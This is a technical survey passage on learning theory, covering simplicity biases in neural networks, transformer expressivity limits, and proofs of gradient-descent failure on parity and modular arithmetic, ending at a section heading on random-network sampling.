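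These results concern the global optimum, the best network among all networks of all sizes. Musat does not prove whether training reaches it, and no algorithm can reach it in every case. An algorithm that always found the smallest norm would give arbitrarily large lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, which the argument that K is uncomputable rules out. Weight decay can therefore push a network towards short programs without ever finding the shortest. The paper is a preprint, and Musat states that language models helped extensively in constructing the proofs.

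Musat's partial results suggest that random weights don't favour short programs the way the universal prior does. Suppose one draws every weight independently from the same distribution, in larger and larger networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output on any input, because an output requires a neuron with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. With an average of 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion positions, the probability that a network produces any output is at most 0.2%.

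Making a function's probability fall exponentially with its smallest norm doesn't reproduce the universal prior either. The norm grows more slowly than K, while the number of functions with complexity up to K grows roughly like 2^K, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Musat leaves open whether networks with ever more non-zero weights could still give a reasonable prior over programs. Experiments with random weights in networks without loops have found a strong preference for simple functions.

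### Circuits and formulas in networks without loops

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out every short program, so program length is a poor measure of what is simple for it. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, instead measures simplicity by circuit size, the number of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) needed to compute a function on inputs of a fixed length. A short program that loops a million times may need a very large circuit. Jacot expects a learner that looks for the smallest circuit to do worse than one that looks for the shortest program mainly on tasks where the program's running time far exceeds its length.

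Jacot's proof uses residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. A circuit can only approximate the networks' real-valued outputs, so Jacot classifies functions by how quickly the circuit must grow as the allowed error ε shrinks. A function with rate γ needs at most a constant multiple of ε^(−γ) gates. With γ = 3, halving the error can take 8 times as many gates. Jacot estimates from published error rates that γ is around 18 for language models, so halving their error could take about 262,000 times as many.

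When γ is greater than 2, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are. To approximate the sum, one can average a random sample of the functions, which takes on the order of ε^(−2) terms for an error of ε. Accurate circuits are already larger than that when γ exceeds 2, and the proof limits the total size by averaging many rough circuits and only a few accurate ones. This bound makes the problem approximately convex, which often lets an optimiser avoid getting stuck in poor solutions. Without it, no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute force.

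Jacot measures a network's weights by summing their absolute values, each multiplied by a factor that reflects how strongly the weight can affect the output. If the total is R, one can remove all but about R²/ε² connections without changing the output by more than ε, and convert what remains into a circuit of roughly that size. Jacot also builds a network from a sequence of circuits, but converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimising R therefore guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most the square of the smallest possible size, apart from constants and logarithmic terms. If 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could still have about a million.

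The measure also mixes circuit size with smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but the jump makes it complex for Jacot's networks. Ordinary weight decay does not minimise R, because the factors depend on the other weights and on the network's activity. Jacot hopes to find a similar measure for which gradient descent provably reaches an approximate solution, but has not yet found one.

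For some very small networks, the match between weights and descriptions is exact. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks that correspond one-to-one to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join AND clauses with OR. For example, "exactly one of x and y is true" becomes (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y), which has four literals (appearances of a variable or its negation).

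The doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), which includes this work, explains the construction. Each hidden neuron checks one clause. A weight of 1 requires the input to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The output neuron checks whether any clause holds. Each non-zero weight in the first layer represents one literal, so the smallest number of these weights needed to compute a function equals the length of its shortest formula.

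A parity function computes whether the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd. In disjunctive normal form, parity of k bits needs 2^(k − 1) clauses of k literals each, one for every combination with an odd number of ones. The three measures therefore give very different values for the same function.

| Measure | Type of network | Cost of parity on 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Looped transformer (Musat) | One short loop |
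| Circuit size | Residual network (Jacot) | 19 exclusive-or operations of a few gates each |
| Formula length | Two-layer network (Mingard) | 10,485,760 literals |

Mingard trained the two-layer networks on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. Because the weights can't vary continuously, Mingard replaced gradient descent with a random search that accepted or rejected small changes. Without weight decay, the search eventually learned parity on up to four bits, but on six or seven bits the test accuracy never rose above chance. Weight decay improved the results for up to four bits, and on four-bit parity the network reached the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. On seven-bit parity, more training data lowered test accuracy. In this small case, the bias towards short formulas helped when a short formula existed, but not when the pattern had a long formula, even though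 its program was short.

### Choosing the shortest network directly

A learner could pick the network with the shortest description instead of relying on small weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* that this works for ordinary feedforward networks when a short program generated the labels. They define a small programming language with loops, simple conditions, addition and comparison. For any program in this language and any limit N, they construct a network that matches the program's output on every input up to N. The network can be enormous, but many of its parts are copies of each other, and the description can store a repeated part once along with the number of repetitions.

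For a program with S statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the network's description length is at most a constant times S³V² ln B. Few networks have descriptions that short, so the counting argument behind the Occam bound applies. The shortest network that fits n examples has an average error of at most a constant times

S³V² ln B / n.

Chatterjee and Sudijono apply this to prime numbers. The training examples are n whole numbers drawn at random up to N, each labeled as prime or not. The error of the shortest network is at most a constant times (ln N)/n, although nobody designed the network to detect primes. But about 1 in ln N of the numbers are prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error of only about 1/ln N. The bound shows that the shortest network has learned something about primes only when n is much larger than (ln N)². For numbers up to a billion,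 (ln N)² is about 430, but the constant could be large, since S³V² is already 16,807 for a program with seven statements and seven variables.

The result extends to wrong labels. If a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, the shortest network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, has an error of at most a multiple of ρ plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. But the theorem assumes that the learner can find this network by comparing all networks that fit the data. Chatterjee and Sudijono's prime-checking program multiplies every pair of numbers up to its input, which takes about 10^18 multiplications for an input near a billion. A network that carried out each of these steps would also be too large to build.

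Shaw and colleagues use a two-part code as their training objective. It adds the bits that describe the network to the bits needed to record the correct labels, given the network's predictions. Suppose a 1,000-bit network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of 50,000 examples. Recording the labels takes about 725 bits, for a total of 1,725. If a 10,000-bit network gives each correct label a probability of 0.999, recording the labels takes only about 72 bits, but the total is 10,072, so the first network scores better on the objective.

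Shaw and colleagues prove that some codes for transformers come within a constant of the best two-part code of any kind as the limits on time and memory grow. In their construction, a row of extra input vectors holds a program, and the rest of the transformer interprets it. The result depends on how the code assigns lengths to networks, and this code gives each such set of weights the length of the program it holds. They also build a version with smoothly varying weights that keeps the guarantee.

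This guarantee constrains the description length of only some of the functions a transformer can represent. Shaw and colleagues also note that emulating a machine step by step wastes the transformer's ability to do many calculations in parallel. Musat's theorem uses the ordinary norm instead of a specially designed code, but it requires a looped network. Neither result solves the search problem on which standard optimisers failed in Shaw and colleagues' experiment.

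### Volume as a measure of simplicity

The measures so far rate individual settings of the weights. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, instead measures how large a region of settings performs almost equally well. If a fraction p of weight settings drawn uniformly from a large box have an error within ε of the best, then locating a near-optimal network takes −log₂ p bits. This number of bits is the network's effective complexity.

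For example, let two weights u and v each range from −1 to 1. If the error is u² + v², both weights must be close to zero for the error to be small, and the settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε. If the error is just u², v has no effect, and the settings with error below ε form a strip of width 2√ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10, so locating a good setting takes 6.6 more bits in the first case and 3.3 in the second. Both networks have two weights, but the second is effectively as complex as a network with one. In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip.

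Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses volume to derive a bound like the one for mixtures of rules. Choose any setting w of the weights. Some fraction of the box contains networks whose log-probabilities are within ε bits of those of w on every possible input. Let C be −log₂ of that fraction. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on the whole box then satisfies, over N predictions,

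expected total loss of the learner ≤ expected total loss of w + C + Nε.

The proof follows the one for mixtures, with this region in place of a single rule. The region has weight 2^(−C), and each network in it assigns the data at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w assigns it. The learner's total loss over N predictions is therefore at most C + Nε bits more than w's. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the difference is at most 1,100 bits over 100,000 predictions, or 0.011 bits per prediction.

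Standard singular learning theory assumes that examples come independently from one distribution, so it requires networks to agree only on average. Bushnaq's bound also covers new kinds of inputs, but it requires agreement on all of them, which makes the region smaller and C larger. The bound is useful only if w itself predicts well on the new inputs, and it describes an ideal Bayesian learner rather than gradient descent.

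Bushnaq derives a similar bound for programs. Every string of T bits gets equal probability and is run as a program with fixed limits on time and memory. A program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), as in the universal prior, because the other T − L bits can take any value. Similarly, simple networks take up more volume because more of their weights can vary. The mixture bound also holds for every program within the limits.

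No one has proved that these two learners perform about equally well. Bushnaq conjectures that learning with programs is nearly as good as learning with networks, because a program can simulate a network. If the reverse also held, Bayesian learning with networks would come close to universal induction with limited resources, but Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate programs, but even for them a proof was harder than Bushnaq expected. Musat's results on random weights also suggest that being able to run every program does not guarantee that a network's prior favours short ones.

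A rule's volume depends on how well its networks tolerate errors in their weights, as well as on how short its program is. Suppose two rules fit the data equally well. Computing the first takes 10 weights, each of which must be correct to within a thousandth of its range, so specifying them takes about 100 bits. Computing the second takes 20 weights, but some parts of the network compensate for errors in others, so each weight need only be correct to within an eighth of its range. Specifying these takes 60 bits. If the remaining weights have no effect in either case, the second rule takes up about 2^40 times as much volume, although it uses twice as many weights. Musat's norm would favour the first network if all the weights were about the same size. A rule with a short program may therefore have little volume if every network that computes it is sensitive to small errors in its weights,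 and a Bayesian learner would then need more data to find it.

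## Proofs about patterns a network cannot compute or gradient descent cannot find

Trained networks have two limits more serious than needing extra data. Some short programs compute rules that probably no transformer of fixed depth can compute on inputs of every length. Other rules are easy for a network to compute, but gradient descent does not find the right weights in a reasonable time. These patterns come from ordinary tasks such as tracking shuffled cards, checking whether a count is odd, and multiplying, whereas Putnam's argument produces a missed pattern by running a copy of the learner.

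### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer passes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets all positions combine information from other positions at the same time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such networks can compute by comparing them with circuits. These circuits have a fixed depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, but their number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input. The class AC⁰ allows NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. The class TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

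The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit has fixed depth. The type of circuit needed depends on the precision of the network's numbers. With a constant number of bits per number, the transformer computes only functions in AC⁰. With about log n bits for an input of n tokens (20 bits for a million tokens), attention can average n numbers accurately. That step needs majority gates, so the transformer falls within TC⁰. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves this for every common form of attention, including the softmax attention used in real models. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than is practical.

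No AC⁰ circuit computes the majority function, so a transformer with constant precision cannot do so for inputs of every length. That exclusion is certain, but the interesting exclusions for TC⁰ rest on conjectures. One example is the task of finding the final order of five cards after a long list of shuffles. A program can do this with a short loop that applies one shuffle after another. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the task is outside AC⁰ and is commonly conjectured to be outside TC⁰ too. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If it is, as most computer scientists believe, a transformer that answers in one pass cannot solve every problem in P.

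Parity, by contrast, is in TC⁰. Majority gates with some constant inputs can check whether at least k bits are ones, for every k at once. The number of ones is odd if, for some odd k, at least k bits are ones but fewer than k + 1 are. So networks have trouble with parity for another reason.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. To handle 1,000 shuffles, a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, finishing after 10 rounds. Each round needs only a table of 120 × 120 combinations, because five cards have 120 orders. For 256,000 shuffles, 18 rounds are enough. A real model with several dozen layers therefore has enough depth for any list that fits in its input window. If the conjecture holds, the theorem implies that no single setting of the weights is right at every length, even if one is right at every length in the training data.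 The theorem does not predict failure at any particular length.

### Written steps and repeated layers

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the whole computation can be much deeper than the network. In the card task, the model can write down the current order after each shuffle. Each pass then only has to apply one shuffle to the last order written, so 1,000 shuffles take 1,000 written steps.

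The number of steps determines how much power they add. The table gives results for numbers with about log n bits. Most of these results come from Kolaitis and Sengupta. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves the result on regular languages, which include the card task.

| Written steps for n input tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
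| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a program can compute |

The middle two rows assume an idealised attention that averages only over the positions with the highest score.

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A transformer has no tape, but each token it writes can record the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction it then moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up the moves so far to locate the cell, finds the last earlier step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written in that step. If the machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left, it is now in cell 1, which holds the symbol it wrote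 in its second step.

Repeating the layers has a similar effect if the number of repetitions grows with the input, as it can in Musat's looped transformer, because the depth then grows too. A fixed number of repetitions doesn't help, since the network still has a fixed depth.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any architecture that handles all positions in parallel may have similar limits, and this parallelism seems essential for training at very large scale. Written steps offer a partial way around these limits, because when the training text already contains the steps, the network can train on all of them at once and still work through them one by one when it answers. However, all of these positive results show only that suitable weights exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that they do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use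 the steps well.

### Why a short program can need a large network

A program can repeat a calculation in a loop, but a feed-forward network may need a separate copy of the calculation for each repetition. *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) uses a classical theorem to limit how many gates a circuit needs to do the same work as a program. If the program runs for t steps, the circuit needs at most a constant times t log t gates, where the constant depends on the machine that runs the program. A program of a few hundred bits that runs for a million steps could therefore need a circuit of up to about 20 million gates, times the constant. This is an upper limit, and many loops have shortcuts. For example, a simple program takes a million steps to add the numbers from 1 to a million, but a formula gives the answer with one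 multiplication and one division.

The difference in size affects how much data a learner needs. Pinon and colleagues compare a learner that picks the shortest program that fits the examples with one that picks the shortest circuit description. They prove that, for some functions of n bits, the circuit learner needs more examples than the program learner by a factor that grows like 2ⁿ/n. For n = 30, 2ⁿ/n is about 36 million. The function in the proof is the output of a short program that searches all functions of n bits for one that no small circuit can approximate. The search succeeds because there are too few small circuits to approximate every function, but it takes so long that the example has no practical counterpart.

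For programs that finish in polynomial time, the proven advantage is nearly proportional to n, and nobody knows whether it can be much greater. Using the method of Pinon and colleagues to prove that it can would also show that some problem in P needs circuits that grow faster than the input by more than a small factor, which nobody has proved. A proof that the advantage is never greater would imply P ≠ NP, which is also unproven. So Jacot's expectation that circuits and programs differ mainly on slow programs is plausible, but the size of the gap at practical running times is unknown.

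The comparison also assumes networks that never reuse weights. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so they avoid many of the copies, but an ordinary transformer still needs new layers for steps that must happen one after another.

### A billion rules and forty examples

The second limit concerns rules that a small network can compute but training cannot find. Suppose the input has 30 bits, someone secretly picks a subset of them, and the rule is whether the number of ones in that subset is odd (its parity). There are 2³⁰ possible subsets, or about 1.07 billion. Given a general description of parity, 30 bits are enough to specify one subset, because each bit records whether one position is included.

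This pattern is easy by every standard of the ideal theory. If a 30-bit rule fits 1,000 random examples, the Occam bound limits its error to about 2.4%, with at most a 5% chance that the bound fails. Far fewer examples are enough. A wrong subset agrees with each random example with probability 1/2, so after 40 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is about 2³⁰/2⁴⁰, or 0.001.

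Linear algebra finds the subset directly, so a learner doesn't have to go through a billion candidates. With three bits, for example, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for the bits in the subset and 0 for the others. Suppose the input 110 gives "odd", 011 gives "odd" and 111 gives "even". Then v₁ + v₂ is odd, v₂ + v₃ is odd and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even. From the first and third facts, v₃ is 1, so v₂ is 0 by the second and v₁ is 1 by the first. With 30 bits, a computer solves the equations in well under a second.

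Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a neural network on this problem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. For inputs of d bits, they used one hidden layer of 10d neurons, although about 1.5d are enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d increased. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

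### Why the gradient carries so little information

Gradient descent gets information about the target only from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in the weights reduces the error fastest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for parities, this direction is almost the same whichever subset of input bits defines the target.

Let h(x) be the correct answer for input x, written as 1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that says how p(x) changes with each weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient, averaged over all inputs, is

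average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

Only the second term depends on the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero, and in this sense they are perpendicular to each other. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many perpendicular functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average square. Applying this to every entry of g and adding up shows that the squared lengths of the second term, summed over all possible parities, come to at most G², where G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g. If there are |H| equally likely parities, then

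variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / |H|.

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from 1,000 examples can introduce a random error of around G/32, about a thousand times as large. For 100 bits, that limit of G/32,768 falls to about G/10¹⁵.

The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. The bound assumes that the inputs are uniformly random and that every subset is equally likely. If the designer knows the subset, the problem can be easy, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a suitable recurrent network that learns the parity of all the bits. To turn the bound into a proof that training fails, they also assume that the learner sees each gradient with a small error. Practical training involves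 rounding and sampling errors, but sampling errors depend on individual examples, which can contain information about the target.

The problem also arises when the inputs are real numbers instead of bits. Shamir had earlier studied a periodic function applied to a sum of d such numbers with hidden weights, and the 2017 paper restates the result. For smooth input distributions, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as both d and the size of the weights increase.

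### Learning only from averages

Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes the same difficulty more generally. A learner in this model queries the average of some quantity over the data and receives an answer correct to within a fixed tolerance, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on a whole dataset roughly fits this description, because each gradient is a list of averages.

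Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the quantity lies between −1 and 1. By the same argument about squared correlations, at most 10,000 parities give an average more than 0.01 away from the average for coin-toss labels. For all the others, the learner may receive the coin-toss average, which doesn't distinguish between them. Each query therefore rules out at most 10,000 candidates, and finding one of the roughly billion subsets of 30 bits takes more than 100,000 queries. A gradient with a million entries contains a million averages, so this count alone does not rule out success at 30 bits. But at 100 bits, the learner would need about 10²⁶ queries.

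Linear algebra is not subject to the limit because it uses individual examples and exact answers. For the same reason, one wrong label can change its whole solution. Kearns showed that statistical query learners, by contrast, are easy to adapt to noisy labels.

In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove that a statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions if and only if a kernel method can approximate those functions slightly better than a trivial guess. Kernel methods fit a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. They also prove that gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn a function if even a very wide three-layer network cannot approximate it better than the trivial guess.

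For example, a deep network can create a triangular wave by repeatedly folding its input. Twenty folds produce 524,288 peaks, while a shallow network needs at least one neuron for each bend. The deep network can represent the wave exactly with few weights, but gradient descent makes almost no progress towards it. Malach and colleagues assume uniformly random inputs and a standard random initialisation, and they consider gradients averaged over the whole distribution. Such initialisation is common in practice, but uniform inputs are not. Their condition for learning is also necessary but not sufficient, since a shallow network can represent any parity and still fail to learn it.

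### Modular arithmetic and pseudorandom functions

Modular multiplication is another rule with a very short description. Someone picks a secret number a and a known prime p, and the rule maps x to the remainder of ax after division by p. For p = 97 and a = 27, the input 5 gives 135 − 97 = 38. Anyone who sees this one example can recover a by dividing 38 by 5 modulo 97.

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) proves that the variance of the gradient across the possible values of a is at most about 1/√p, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the network. The functions are only approximately perpendicular, so the bound is weaker than for parity. The bound implies that a learner with slightly inaccurate gradients needs more than about p^(1/6) steps. That is only 100 steps for a prime near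 a trillion, but far too many to run for the primes of hundreds of digits used in cryptography.

In experiments, networks have trouble long before the point where the theorem guarantees it. Takhanov and colleagues trained a small network on the closely related task of predicting the fractional part of ax. When a was large, the network's mean squared error never fell below 1/12, the error from always answering 1/2. In earlier experiments by others, networks could learn multiplication and division modulo small primes such as 97 after a long period without visible progress, but they never succeeded with larger primes.

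Efficient algorithms can learn parity and modular multiplication from exact answers, but gradient descent fails to match them. Cryptography provides rules that are probably hard for every learner. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key of, say, 128 random bits. By definition, no efficient algorithm given the program's answers can distinguish them from coin tosses. A learner that predicted new answers noticeably better than chance could make this distinction, so no efficient algorithm can learn the function.

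The data still contain enough information to learn the rule. If the program and its key take up 2,128 bits, the Occam bound for 100,000 random examples limits the error of the shortest rule that fits them to about 1.5%. An ideal learner would therefore succeed, but the search is infeasible. Unlike the gradient-variance theorem, this result does not depend on the training method or on how precisely the computer stores its numbers. It assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is unproven and would imply P ≠ NP. Cryptographers try to make ciphers pseudorandom, so some rules of this kind are in daily use, but few natural datasets should contain them.

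### Hard problems without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can fail on provably hard problems without getting stuck in a local minimum, which is how people often explain such failures. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse, although much better settings exist elsewhere.

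Tree tensor networks arrange simple units in a tree. Each unit combines the outputs of the units below it by multiplying them and taking weighted sums. A unit can act as any logic gate, so the tree can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity. These networks can therefore represent targets that gradient descent on the whole distribution cannot learn in polynomial time.

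Furman and colleagues prove that a local minimum is always a perfect solution if its weights have the smallest possible norm for the function they compute. Even without this condition, any imperfect setting of the weights can be changed continuously to reach a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero although some direction leads downhill. For parity, one such point occurs where every weight is 1/2 and the network gives both answers equal scores. Furman and colleagues prove that, close to this point, moving a distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), where n is the number of input bits. At an ordinary saddle point, the loss can fall by about a constant times r². For r = 0.1, that is 0.01 times a constant, while the bound for parity on 32 bits is 10⁻¹⁷ times a constant. An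 optimiser near this point would therefore have almost no downhill slope to follow.

The theorem applies only when the network can represent the target exactly, the loss is the squared error over all inputs, and the units form a tree. Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear when these conditions fail. The smallest-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because an idealised version of gradient descent preserves it if it holds at the start. Ordinary networks meet few of the other conditions, and the paper does not prove that training on parity passes near the flat saddle point. The result does show that a landscape without bad local minima is not necessarily easy to train on.

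### Parities with few relevant bits

Gradient descent can learn parity when few of the bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities in which only k of the n input bits are relevant. The networks learned small instances in roughly n^O(k) steps, or n to a power proportional to k, which nearly matches the lower limit for statistical query learners. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible subsets of three bits but about 1.2 billion subsets of six. The number of training steps is therefore moderate for small k but soon becomes impractical as k grows.

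In these runs the accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues show that the network makes steady progress throughout rather than searching blindly for the right subset, although a blind search would also take about n^O(k) steps. The gradient pushes the weights on relevant bits slightly differently from the others, and training gradually amplifies the difference. This progress doesn't show up in the loss or the error rate, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that a network is learning nothing. The result also suggests that the difficulty of a parity for these networks depends on the number of relevant bits and not on program length, since a program for parity is short whether the relevant bits are few or many.

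### Networks built to imitate other learners

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, a network of polynomial size can learn it too, using stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. This result, which covers parity on any number of bits, seems to contradict the failures above. It still holds when the gradients contain a limited amount of noise.

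The explanation is that Abbe and Sandon choose the initial weights, rather than drawing them at random, so that the training updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as one based on linear algebra. These weights don't depend on the function to be learned, so the network still has to learn the function from the examples. It can do so because the gradient from a single example contains details that are lost when gradients are averaged over many examples.

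For larger batches, Abbe and Sandon prove that the error on new cases is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the number of examples per step, σ is the amount of noise added to the gradients, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. J measures how far the updates would move the weights if the labels were random. For parity on 100 bits, C is negligible, and if m is astronomically large, the error stays close to 1/2. But with a batch of a million examples, the last factor is about 0.03, so the bound gives no guarantee once J is more than 16 times σ. Ordinary training has many steps and little deliberate noise, so it could easily exceed this ratio. The theorem shows how failure depends on batch size, but it does not prove that a typical training run fails.

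*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) locates the boundary more exactly. Let b be the batch size and ρ the precision of the gradients. If bρ² grows faster than the logarithm of the input size, gradient descent with a polynomial number of weights and steps is no more powerful than statistical queries. With fine enough precision (small enough ρ), it can simulate any learning algorithm at any batch size. For a batch of a million examples, bρ² is 100 at a precision of 0.01 but only 0.01 at a precision of 0.0001. Because the results concern growth with input size, they cannot classify a single training run, but they show that practical settings could fall on either side.

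*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) gives another construction. It attaches extra layers to an existing network so that each gradient step carries out one step of a chosen training algorithm. When the algorithm finishes, a built-in switch passes the resulting weights to the original network. One version needs fewer than 12 extra layers, whose width grows in proportion to the algorithm's memory, but the loss can rise during training. A version in which the loss never rises needs layers large enough to represent every possible state of the algorithm. Welper says the construction is not meant for practical use.

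These results show that a theorem about what gradient descent cannot learn must restrict the initial weights, noise or batch size, unless the pattern is one that no efficient algorithm can learn. Pseudorandom functions are such patterns, so even a specially built network cannot learn them. For parity, the restriction on initial weights matters most in practice. A standard random initialisation contains no program for linear algebra, and these proofs give no reason to expect one to appear by chance.

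### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity also becomes easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps of computing it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) studies a transformer that combines the relevant bits two at a time, then combines the results the same way. During training, the network receives the correct value of each intermediate result before it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing. The paper proves that one gradient update is then enough, with high probability, to learn the parity to good accuracy.

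Suppose the secret subset contains 16 of 30 bits. Without intermediate values, the network has to find one of 145,422,675 subsets of that size from the final answer alone. Intermediate values reduce this to 15 separate choices, each of one pair from at most 946. If the bits are written as 1 and −1, the product of the two correct inputs equals the intermediate value in every example, while the product of a wrong pair equals it only about half the time. This gives the gradient a strong signal at every stage.

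Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed the same effect with images. Each input consisted of one or more small pictures of a line, and the network had to compute the parity of the number of lines that sloped a certain way. When trained only on the final answer, it succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When it also received the slope of each line during training, it learned the task within 2,500 steps for every number of pictures they tested.

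Both results require labels for the intermediate steps, and whoever provides those labels must already know how to break the problem down. In the parity theorem, the labels nearly reveal the subset. Language models get similar help from worked solutions in their training text, but only for methods that someone has already written down. If nobody knows the steps of a rule, the network must search for it using only the final answers.

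## Sampling random networks to see which functions they favour

A standard network can compute many functions, and the failures of gradient descent on hard-to-find rules don't settle which ones it favours. Researchers can measure this directly for a small network by drawing all its weights at random, recording which function it computes, and repeating. The share of draws that produce a function estimates its probability under the network's prior over functions.

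This method comes from work on other systems. In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis reported that many processes that turn inputs into outputs strongly favour simple outputs when the inputs are random. In RNA folding, for example, the structures that the most sequences fold into are also the simplest and most symmetric (Fink, 2026, *Why AI works*). Also in 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found a similar bias in networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, change the strength of the bias in their experiments. They point out that nobody could change it very much in earlier work, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good generalisation.

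### A hundred million random networks

The main test system takes seven bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 outputs describes a function completely. That gives 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network has ten hidden layers of 40 neurons each and roughly 15,000 weights, and with suitable weights it can compute any of these functions. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights a hundred million times from a normal distribution centred on zero.

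Some functions came up repeatedly in these draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance that any two of the draws would give the same function would be about 10^(−23). The functions' probabilities closely follow Zipf's law, under which the function ranked r by frequency has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws.

Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. It splits the string of answers into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. It then counts the words in both reading directions and multiplies the average by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, 128. For example, the function that copies the last input bit gives 010101..., which splits into 0, 1 and one long repetition, so its complexity is 21. The two constant functions have the lowest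 value, 7. Random strings reach values as high as 179, although any of them can be written out in 128 bits, so the measure overstates high complexities.

The functions that appeared most often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured complexity by the length of a logical formula. The finding is not true by definition, because the Lempel-Ziv score does not come from the network's prior, though Sterkenburg objects to treating that score as a measure of universal simplicity.

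### Why frequent functions must be simple

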